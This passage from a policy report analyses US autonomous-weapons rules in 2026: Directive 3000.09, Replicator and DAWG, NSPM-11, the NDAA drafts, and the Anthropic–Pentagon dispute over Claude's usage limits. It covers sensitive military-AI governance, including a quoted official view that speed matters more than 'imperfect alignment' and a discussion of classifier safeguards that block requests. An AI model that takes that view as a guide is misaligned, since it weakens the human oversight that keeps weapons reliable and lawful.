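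Replicator's defenders credit it with speeding up a slow system. T.S. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took command. A year later, the brigade had Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and in exercises the commander found some of them to be among its most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen expects the program's most important effect to be at sea, where he thinks it helped put the Navy on course to have perhaps the world's largest fleet of uncrewed boats by the late 2020s.

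Kumar defends Replicator more for its methods. The team learned to work in parallel on steps that the department usually does one after another, and it created a process for bringing small companies up to cybersecurity standards. The current Pentagon leadership is less impressed. The department told the Washington Times that Replicator was one of many cases in which it had bypassed the existing purchasing system, and that Hegseth's reforms were meant to make such workarounds unnecessary.

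T.S. Allen and Kumar are defending their own work, but the brigade's experience is a real improvement, and orders for thousands of drones helped companies expand production. T.S. Allen still thinks the military needs about ten times what Replicator delivered, especially on land. Through the program, the department bought drones faster than usual, but not as fast as Hicks had promised.

### Whether the review caused the delay

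The senior review was probably not what slowed Replicator down. Most of the named systems probably didn't need it, and the published accounts of the shortfall list many obstacles without mentioning it. T.S. Allen described drones that companies were still building, whereas a delay in the review should have left finished drones waiting for three signatures.

The directive could still have influenced which drones the program chose. With only two years, officials had good reason to avoid any weapon that needed two senior approvals. They would also have preferred drones that were ready to build, and in 2023 those mostly left the choice of target to a person. Both motives lead to the same purchases, so the list of chosen systems cannot show which mattered more. A list of rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them would be better evidence.

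The directive's testing rules, which also apply to exempt weapons, are another possible cause. Realistic tests take time, especially when many drones must work together. But the military would need most of those tests anyway to find out whether the drones worked. The faults listed by the brigade staff suggest that Replicator's problem was closer to too little testing than too much.

Replicator is therefore weak evidence about whether the directive can handle autonomous weapons in large numbers.

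### Replicator 2

In September 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin gave Replicator a second task, defending against small drones. In August 2025, Hegseth moved its resources into a new organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. The directive is less of an obstacle to this task, because supervised defenses against drones can be exempt from senior review.

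### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In late 2025, the department moved the rest of Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under US Special Operations Command. The group focuses on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate program called Drone Dominance buys small ones for frontline units, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*. *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), written Senate testimony by the group's director, describes operators and engineers working side by side to find the limits of new technology, but does not mention Directive 3000.09.

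The group's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $225.9 million. For 2027, the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary defense budget, and the rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending bills with a simple majority. Defense One notes that the group would have up to five years to commit this money, which would help because it lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to spend $54 billion in one year.

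Congress has not provided the money. It has not passed a full defense budget for 2027, and a stopgap law freezes the Pentagon's spending levels through 11 December 2026 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). In late November, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

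The ordinary spending bills provide much less. The House version includes $1 billion for the group, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill*. The Senate version adds $3 billion but spreads it across the services, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even if the group received both the $1 billion from the ordinary request and the Senate's $3 billion, it would have about 7 percent of what the administration wanted, though still four times Replicator's planned budget.

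The Senate committee also objects to paying for long-term needs with one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law, the department had committed only half of the law's defense money. Replicator's history supports the objection to one-time money, since companies are more likely to build factories when they expect orders to continue.

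DAWG is more likely than Replicator to need the senior review. Its larger drones could fly hundreds of kilometers across the Pacific, where an enemy would try to jam their links and target ships would keep moving. This would give commanders more reason to want drones that can search an area for any enemy warship, and such drones would need senior approval.

Defense One reports growing anxiety in Congress that the directive is not equipped for this scale, and argues that no one could keep a human "in the loop" for thousands of drones. The directive does not require a human in the loop, but it does require human judgment. The harder problem is whether one commander can know enough about what thousands of drones might encounter to exercise that judgment.

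The group wants software that it can install on any cheap drone, and the department has chosen the company Shield AI to put its AI pilot, Hivemind, on a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. An update that let the software select targets could turn thousands of exempt drones into autonomous weapons at once. That change would need senior approval, so the department would need to track software versions as carefully as it tracks the drones.

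### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" and combine buying drones with using them in operations. Each service would also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

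The command does not yet fully exist. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, with a target date of 1 October 2027. In a memo of 30 November, the team's leaders set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump their choice of commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They also planned to consult Congress by the end of December about the legal powers the command needs. If Congress does not pass the legislation, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

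Money could be a bigger obstacle, because Hegseth can delegate legal powers without a new law but needs Congress to provide the funds. The funds to start the command were also supposed to come from reconciliation, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command in its defense policy bill for 2027. The command would have limited powers to buy equipment and special powers to test it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). A single organization that buys, tests and uses drones could fix faults quickly, which Replicator struggled to do. But it would also have a strong interest in its drones passing its own tests, and the three officials in a senior review might have to rely on those test results.

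## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the bills to make it law

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. News and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no sign of an updated text. Meanwhile, both chambers of Congress had been working on bills that would write rules for military AI into law, where Hegseth could not change them alone.

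### What the president ordered

The order is a single sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The updated directive must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year.

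The memorandum's general policy requires agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test it rigorously and make sure it is reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not specify which barriers are unnecessary or which parts of the directive to change. It blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and the directive's review procedure, which needs three senior signatures at each of two stages, is an obvious candidate for change. Hegseth could follow the order by cutting one of the two approvals, or by keeping both and setting a deadline for each decision.

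The memorandum could even make some rules stricter. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". As with the department's "governable" principle, it is unclear whether someone must be able to do this for each missile in flight. If so, the definition would rule out missiles that nobody can contact after launch, but a department in a hurry will probably prefer a more lenient reading.

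The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only in a complaint that rival countries neglect it. Respect for the chain of command is not a substitute for human judgment, because a commander with full authority to launch a drone may still not know whether there are tractors in the search area. The memorandum contains no instruction to drop the department's standard of human judgment, but no express instruction to keep it either.

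Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, writes that the memorandum orders a "sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails" on military AI. That description fits the memorandum as a whole, which cancels Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. It may overstate the change to the directive, which predates Biden's memorandum and which the president wants updated rather than cancelled. The 2023 text should therefore stay in force until the department signs a replacement.

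The annual review may matter more in the long run than the 90-day deadline. The 2012 text lasted ten years, even though people inside the department misread it for much of that time. A yearly review could catch such a problem much sooner. But weapons take years to develop, so the Army might get its first approval for a drone under one version of the rules and have to seek the second under another. Each review would also give officials who dislike a safeguard another chance to remove it.

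### No public revision by December

The simplest explanation for the missing text is that it is late. Ninety days include only about 60 working days, and the department's rules allow 160 working days for coordinating a new directive after it is drafted. Keeping the text within the 12-page limit also adds work for the drafters.

The Department of Defense could also have issued a revision in secret. It cleared the 2023 text for public release but does not have to release a new one, and NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex by the same September deadline. By law, the department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. If Hegseth had signed a new version on 3 September, the committees should have known by early October, but they would not have to tell the public either.

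There is no public evidence of a secret revision, and keeping the whole directive secret would be impractical because program managers and contractors need to know which weapons require approval. A public directive with a few classified provisions seems more likely. Until a revised text is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the definitions, exemptions, approving officials, waiver rules or testing rules will change.

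The department began reorganizing its forces without waiting for the new rules. Vincent reports that the team building the Autonomous Warfare Command planned to send implementation guidance to the whole military and direct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026. If the directive is still unfinished, the military is preparing to use autonomous weapons on a large scale without knowing what the approval rules will be.

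### The case for revision and Senator Gallego's objections

One argument for revising the directive is that software now performs more tasks in weapons the directive treats as semi-autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal and identify and prioritize targets with onboard cameras and software. Under the 2023 text, these drones would probably count as semi-autonomous, the same class as an anti-tank missile that a soldier locks onto one tank. A rewrite could keep that classification but require stronger tests when software ranks the targets.

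Tan also argues that the war in Iran has shown AI automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires. The directive contains little about those steps because its rules are about weapons, which is an argument for making it cover more systems.

Hegseth has made a different case for change, based on speed. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, he complained about committee cycles "measured in months and years" and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as people intend. The speech was about military AI in general, not the directive. If he applied the same reasoning to the rewrite, the directive would have fewer steps, whereas Tan's proposals would mostly add detail.

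There is better evidence that the directive needs clearer definitions than that it needs fewer approvals. Specialists can point to weapons that they struggle to classify. But no public record shows that the senior review has delayed a finished weapon, and most of the known causes of Replicator's delays lay outside the review. The department may have secret examples, which it could at least show to the committees.

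A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rushed update. He argued that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An ally that lost citizens this way might restrict US bases or close its airspace to US aircraft. An adversary that understood this would have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded weapons into attacking the wrong people.

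Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. Among other things, he wanted to know:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on an AI system's recommendations
- whether the department had assessed if adversaries might use incidents to undermine US access to allied territory
- whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory
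- whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analyzing and reducing civilian harm.

Gallego sent a copy to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose signature a weapon needs before formal development.

The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 support the first half of Gallego's argument more than the second, since Britain stayed in the war after losing two airmen. A host country that had not joined a war but lost civilians in it would probably be less forgiving. Gallego wrote before any new text was public, so his letter describes what a bad revision might do and is not evidence of what the department has changed. Keeping the 2023 text would not fully address his concerns, because it does not require senior review of software that only recommends targets.

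### What the Senate committee would write into law

On 10 June, five days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Arms Control Today reports that most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons comes from a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee also used substantial parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly introduced it on 4 June, a day before the president signed NSPM-11, so the push for legislation was not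 just a reaction to the rewrite. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may help explain why Republicans accepted a framework that Democrats had written.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This is not a ban on killer robots in the sense that campaigners use the phrase. The draft turns the directive's existing standard into a legal requirement, and an autonomous weapon that meets the standard would still be allowed. (The draft does ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and it restricts the use of AI to monitor people in the United States.)

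The table below compares the 2023 directive with the main provisions that Arms Control Today describes.

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design must allow appropriate levels of judgment | The department must ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment |
| Responsibility | People who authorize or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law | Design and use must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
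| Supervision | Necessary only for some exemptions | Systems must allow human supervision |
| Stopping an attack | A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or get an operator's input | Systems must include methods for intervention or termination |
| Manual control | No general requirement | Fail-safe mechanisms must make it possible |
| Information for operators | Controls must give feedback on the weapon's status | Systems must provide adequate monitoring data |
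| Records | A written record that a weapon is exempt, but no express rule about individual targets | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Senior review | Required by department policy | Required by law |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | A similar standard, with criteria set in law and responsibility given to the testing office |
| Incidents | No shared repository | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
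| Wider use | No instruction to use more autonomy | Urges the department to "maximize uses" |

The change from allowing human judgment to ensuring it could matter a lot. Under the directive, designers can satisfy the main requirement with a screen that shows the operator what the weapon has found, even if the operator then approves every target without looking. A duty to ensure judgment would also cover what operators do, and the department might have to check how long they spend on each decision or how often they reject a suggestion. The draft still leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open, so the department would decide how much judgment to ensure.

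The supervision requirement could be an even larger change, depending on how the final law treats weapons that lose contact with their operators. If an operator had to be able to watch and stop the drone throughout its search of a box on the map for T-72 tanks, the Army could not use it where the enemy was jamming its link. The same rule would prohibit Horowitz's imagined missile, which nobody can recall after launch. It would in effect ban autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop, even though the committee otherwise endorses autonomous weapons.

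The rule could also be read to require that a system have a supervision mode but let commanders send it where that mode does not work. The drone would then comply, and the rule would add little protection in the places where the military most wants autonomy. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to maximize its use of these technologies, so it probably did not mean to ban every weapon that works without a link. Congress should settle the point in the text so that it is not left to the department's lawyers.

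Keeping records is difficult for a one-way attack drone, which destroys its onboard records when it hits the target. It would have to transmit them first, and jamming might prevent that. The word "logic" is also hard to apply to image-recognition software, since engineers often cannot explain why a neural network labeled a particular shape a tank. The drone could still save the image, the software version and the system's confidence score. Those records would not fully explain a mistake, but they would help investigators find out whether the software had mislabeled a tractor as a tank or an operator had drawn the box in the wrong place.

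The incident repository would help with mistakes that seem minor when each unit sees only its own. For example, it could have collected the poor training results of Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, where an official deciding whether to trust automatic mode could find them. But no one would have to act on what the repository contains, so it would be more useful with a rule that certain patterns of failure trigger a new senior review.

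The draft's testing standard largely repeats the directive's. Weapons must work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and be robust enough to "minimize failures". If Congress copied the word "minimize" without the directive's lenient definition, the legal standard could be stricter than the current one. The testing office would be responsible for all this despite its recent cuts. A legal duty would help the office argue for more funding but would not by itself provide the testers it needs.

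In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomes the repository and the requirement to review and verify different AI models. Rocco writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has asked Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement. Arms Control Today focuses more on how far the committee endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons. Both descriptions are fair, because the draft would add conditions for these weapons while encouraging the department to use them more.

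### A wider definition in another Senate bill

Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed a definition that would cover far more weapons than the directive's. The Office of Senator Schiff's *HALO Act Text* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention by or communication with an operator. The directive's definition covers only weapons that can both select and engage targets.

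That "or" would greatly widen the definition. When a soldier locks an ordinary anti-tank missile onto a tank and fires, the missile steers itself into the target. Because it engages the tank without further help, it could count as autonomous under Schiff's wording, although the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. A wide definition would stop a service from avoiding the rules by leaving one small decision to an operator. It would also apply the rules to thousands of weapons already in use that cause little dispute, which could leave reviewers less time for the searching drone. The Senate committee would do better to keep "select and engage" for the senior review and use a wider definition for lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

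### The House version and AI that plans attacks

The House Armed Services Committee concentrated on software that helps people decide what to attack. Its version of the act would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The new guidelines would apply to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. That includes developing target lists and "weaponeering", which means working out what weapons to use against a target and how many.

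This would close a large gap in the 2023 text. Under the House committee's version, a program that lists enemy tanks for an officer to approve would need its own rules even if it never controlled a weapon.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said the department had used a lot of AI for strike planning in the war with Iran. Ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI system may account for the same factors, but people often cannot tell how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, agreed that this kind of AI needs congressional oversight, but he worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

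The House committee tells the department to write guidelines but leaves most of their content to the department, so a short guideline telling officers to use their judgment might satisfy the requirement. The Senate committee specifies more of the safeguards itself but concentrates on weapons and the use of force. The two approaches could work well together if the final act applied the Senate's record-keeping rule to the planning software covered by the House provision. An investigator could then see what the program had recommended and what the officer had changed.

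On 16 July, four House members introduced a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would make both autonomous weapons and other military AI subject to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". That phrase emphasizes who answers for an attack, but "appropriate" is as flexible there as in the directive.

### Where the act stands

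The House passed its version of the defense act in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The wording of the committee's planning provision may have changed before the vote.

The Senate version has moved more slowly. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 15 June as S. 4784, but on 23 July senators withdrew a motion to take it up, according to BillTrack50's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee still cited the act by that bill number, which suggests Congress had not finished it. Its exact status in early December is unclear.

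The two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it, and negotiators often drop provisions that appear in only one version. The autonomous weapons rules have a reasonable chance of surviving because the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted them. But the supervision requirement could be hard to keep if the Pentagon argues that it would rule out weapons designed to work under jamming. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems in section 917, which the negotiators may have to consider. If Congress created the command but dropped the rules, it would speed up the use of these weapons while leaving Hegseth in charge of how the department reviews them.

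### What a law would change

At present, a Deputy Secretary could exempt searching drones from the senior review by signing a new version of the directive. If the review were law, Congress would have to amend the law to exempt them. A president could not remove the review by memorandum either, and NSPM-11 itself has to operate "consistent with applicable law".

How much protection this gives would depend on the act's wording. Congress could fix the procedure in place by writing the approving officials and the conditions into the act, or by requiring the review in Directive 3000.09 as it stood on a particular date. If the act only required the department to follow the directive "or any successor", Hegseth could comply by issuing a much weaker one. The wording matters especially in 2026 because the president has already ordered a rewrite, and Congress may have to vote before the public sees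 the new version.

Writing the details into law would also make them harder to change. If a law had named the under secretary whose office the department split in 2018, Congress might have needed to amend it to make clear who should sign. Congress passes a defense act nearly every year, so it could correct such problems, though not as quickly as a Deputy Secretary can. A sensible compromise would be to put the two approvals and the main conditions into law and leave technical testing methods to the department.

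Even a well-drafted law would not require senior approval for every autonomous weapon. If Congress kept the current exemptions, a supervised gun that shoots down missiles would still go through ordinary procurement. A service could also avoid the review by calling a weapon semi-autonomous, unless someone outside the service checked the classification. Congress would have to enforce the law mainly through hearings and budgets, because courts rarely intervene in decisions about weapons. The records and the incident repository would help, because the committees could ask for evidence about particular failures instead of relying on the department's general assurances.

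The waiver is the easiest way for the department to get around a legal requirement. If the law kept the waiver in its current form, an official could still exempt weapons from review one at a time, even without the power to abolish the review. Congress could limit this by making each waiver expire after, say, a year unless the three senior officials had reviewed the weapon by then.

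## When AI suppliers forbid what the department permits

The Defense Department depends on private companies for its most capable AI, and a company can refuse to let the military use its product in a weapon that the directive allows. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused in February 2026. In response, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court in November.

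### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. It also gives the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

The wording "any lawful use" allows more than the directive does, because the senior review and many of the directive's other conditions are department policy, not law. A company that accepts this wording therefore agrees in advance to any legal use that the department's later policies permit.

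The strategy also shows how a general-purpose model like Claude could end up controlling weapons. The drone that searches for T-72 tanks would probably run small, specialized image-recognition software. But one of the strategy's main projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If an agent picked targets from intelligence reports and sent drones to hit them, the agent and drones together would probably count as an autonomous weapon.

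### Anthropic's refusal

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute. The department had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

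In fall 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic official, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

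Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept.

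The department responded by asserting its authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The department also denied wanting the weapons that worried Anthropic. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams.

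That denial does not rule out every weapon Amodei might object to. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. The searching drone could fit that definition, yet the department could say a human is involved because a commander chooses the area and the hour.

### Who should judge reliability

Anthropic and the department both accept that an autonomous weapon should be reliable, but they disagree mainly about who decides whether it is reliable enough. Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails. In a January email, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing military expertise. Similarly, a truck maker can reasonably refuse to certify a truck for a load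 that would break its axle, and the Army would want to know about that limit.

The Army would not let a truck maker choose its routes in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission for an exception to a limit. Such a call is unworkable when missiles are minutes away. Anthropic said in March that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". If so, the contract should have listed any exceptions in advance.

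The realistic tests that the directive requires before fielding could in principle settle whether a weapon is reliable enough. If Anthropic trusted those tests, it could have left the decision to the three senior officials. But the term "any lawful use" would not have required the department to keep the tests or the officials' review. Anthropic also did not name a level of reliability it would accept, which made it easier for the department to see the refusal as an indefinite veto.

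Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI makes possible. That is a view about what the government should be allowed to do, so it is harder to defend as a warning about the product.

### The designation and the two court rulings

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract wording, saying they were "very close".

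In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company objected to Hegseth's use of two laws meant to stop sabotage. Congress sent challenges under one of them to a particular appeals court, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which made it hard to believe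 that the department really feared sabotage. She concluded that the department had illegally punished the company for criticizing it.

In the other case, by contrast, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation on 25 September under a 2018 law on supply chain security (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read that law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. The majority wrote that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training.

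The rulings disagree more about the facts than about the statutes. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But Lin found that the department retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court found that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin also focused on versions of Claude already delivered, which Anthropic cannot change, while the appeals court focused on future versions, which the company can change. Future versions matter to the department because its strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days of public release.

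Every AI company trains new versions, though, so this risk is not specific to Anthropic. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic's refusal set it apart. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors.

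On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Until a court decides otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

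Congress may act too. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense bill would prohibit labeling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would protect companies like Anthropic only if it covered both laws, and the department could still buy from someone else.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The ban in the published contract wording is narrower. The department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

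The limit therefore depends on what the law and the department's policy require. The 2023 directive requires human judgment, which the US government distinguishes from control. Read literally, OpenAI's clause would not stop the department from using the company's models to direct the searching drone once the three officials had approved it.

The next sentence of the contract does name the directive, requiring rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, per "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its models must stay within those standards even if the department changes its rules. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, question whether a contract can do that.

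OpenAI's reading fits the testing rule better than the limit on autonomous weapons. The testing rule cites a dated document, so it probably keeps the 2023 standard if Hegseth issues a new directive. The weapons limit cites only "Department policy", which most naturally means the policy in force when the department uses the model. Unless an unpublished term fixes the date, that limit would probably change whenever the policy does. Fixing the date would not help much anyway, because the policy it preserved would still permit autonomous weapons.

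The clause could also become stricter without any change to its wording. If Congress passed the Senate committee's requirement that autonomous systems allow human supervision, OpenAI could argue that the law now required human control in more cases and that its contract therefore forbade more uses.

OpenAI relies more on technical arrangements. It runs its models in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. It also keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how people use the models), and involves OpenAI staff with security clearances. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This is a good argument about a drone that has to keep working when its link fails, but a weaker one about an agent in a data center that sends targets to drones over a working link. In that case, OpenAI would have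 to rely on its classifiers and staff to notice such use.

### The new rules for suppliers

NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum that ordered the directive rewritten, also directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

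The rule exists for a sensible reason. If a company updated its model overnight and the next morning the model refused to plan routes for a rescue mission, the soldiers waiting for rescue would be in danger whatever the company's motives.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. Agencies can end a contract for default, which means the company broke it, or for convenience, which doesn't require the company to be at fault. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security makes the relationship necessary, and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

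The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may apply it that way, but the text is less clear. A company that refuses a contract term before signing has not disabled anything, and one refusal is not obviously a repeated pattern. A written restriction also gives the company no technical means of preventing use.

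OpenAI's arrangement may fit the rule less well than Anthropic's did. Anthropic could not see or block what the department did with Claude, whereas OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over safeguards that run while the department uses its models. If a safeguard such as a classifier blocks a request, it prevents the department from using the model for that request. The government may have approved these safeguards when it signed the contract, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would need new approval for each update.

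### What each kind of limit can withstand

A supplier can refuse a use outright, tie its limit to law or policy, or build a safeguard into the product or the way it runs. The table compares how durable these limits would probably be.

| Event | Flat refusal in a contract | Limit tied to law or policy | Technical safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department loosens the directive | Stays the same | Loosens, unless the contract fixes a dated version | Stays the same until the company changes it |
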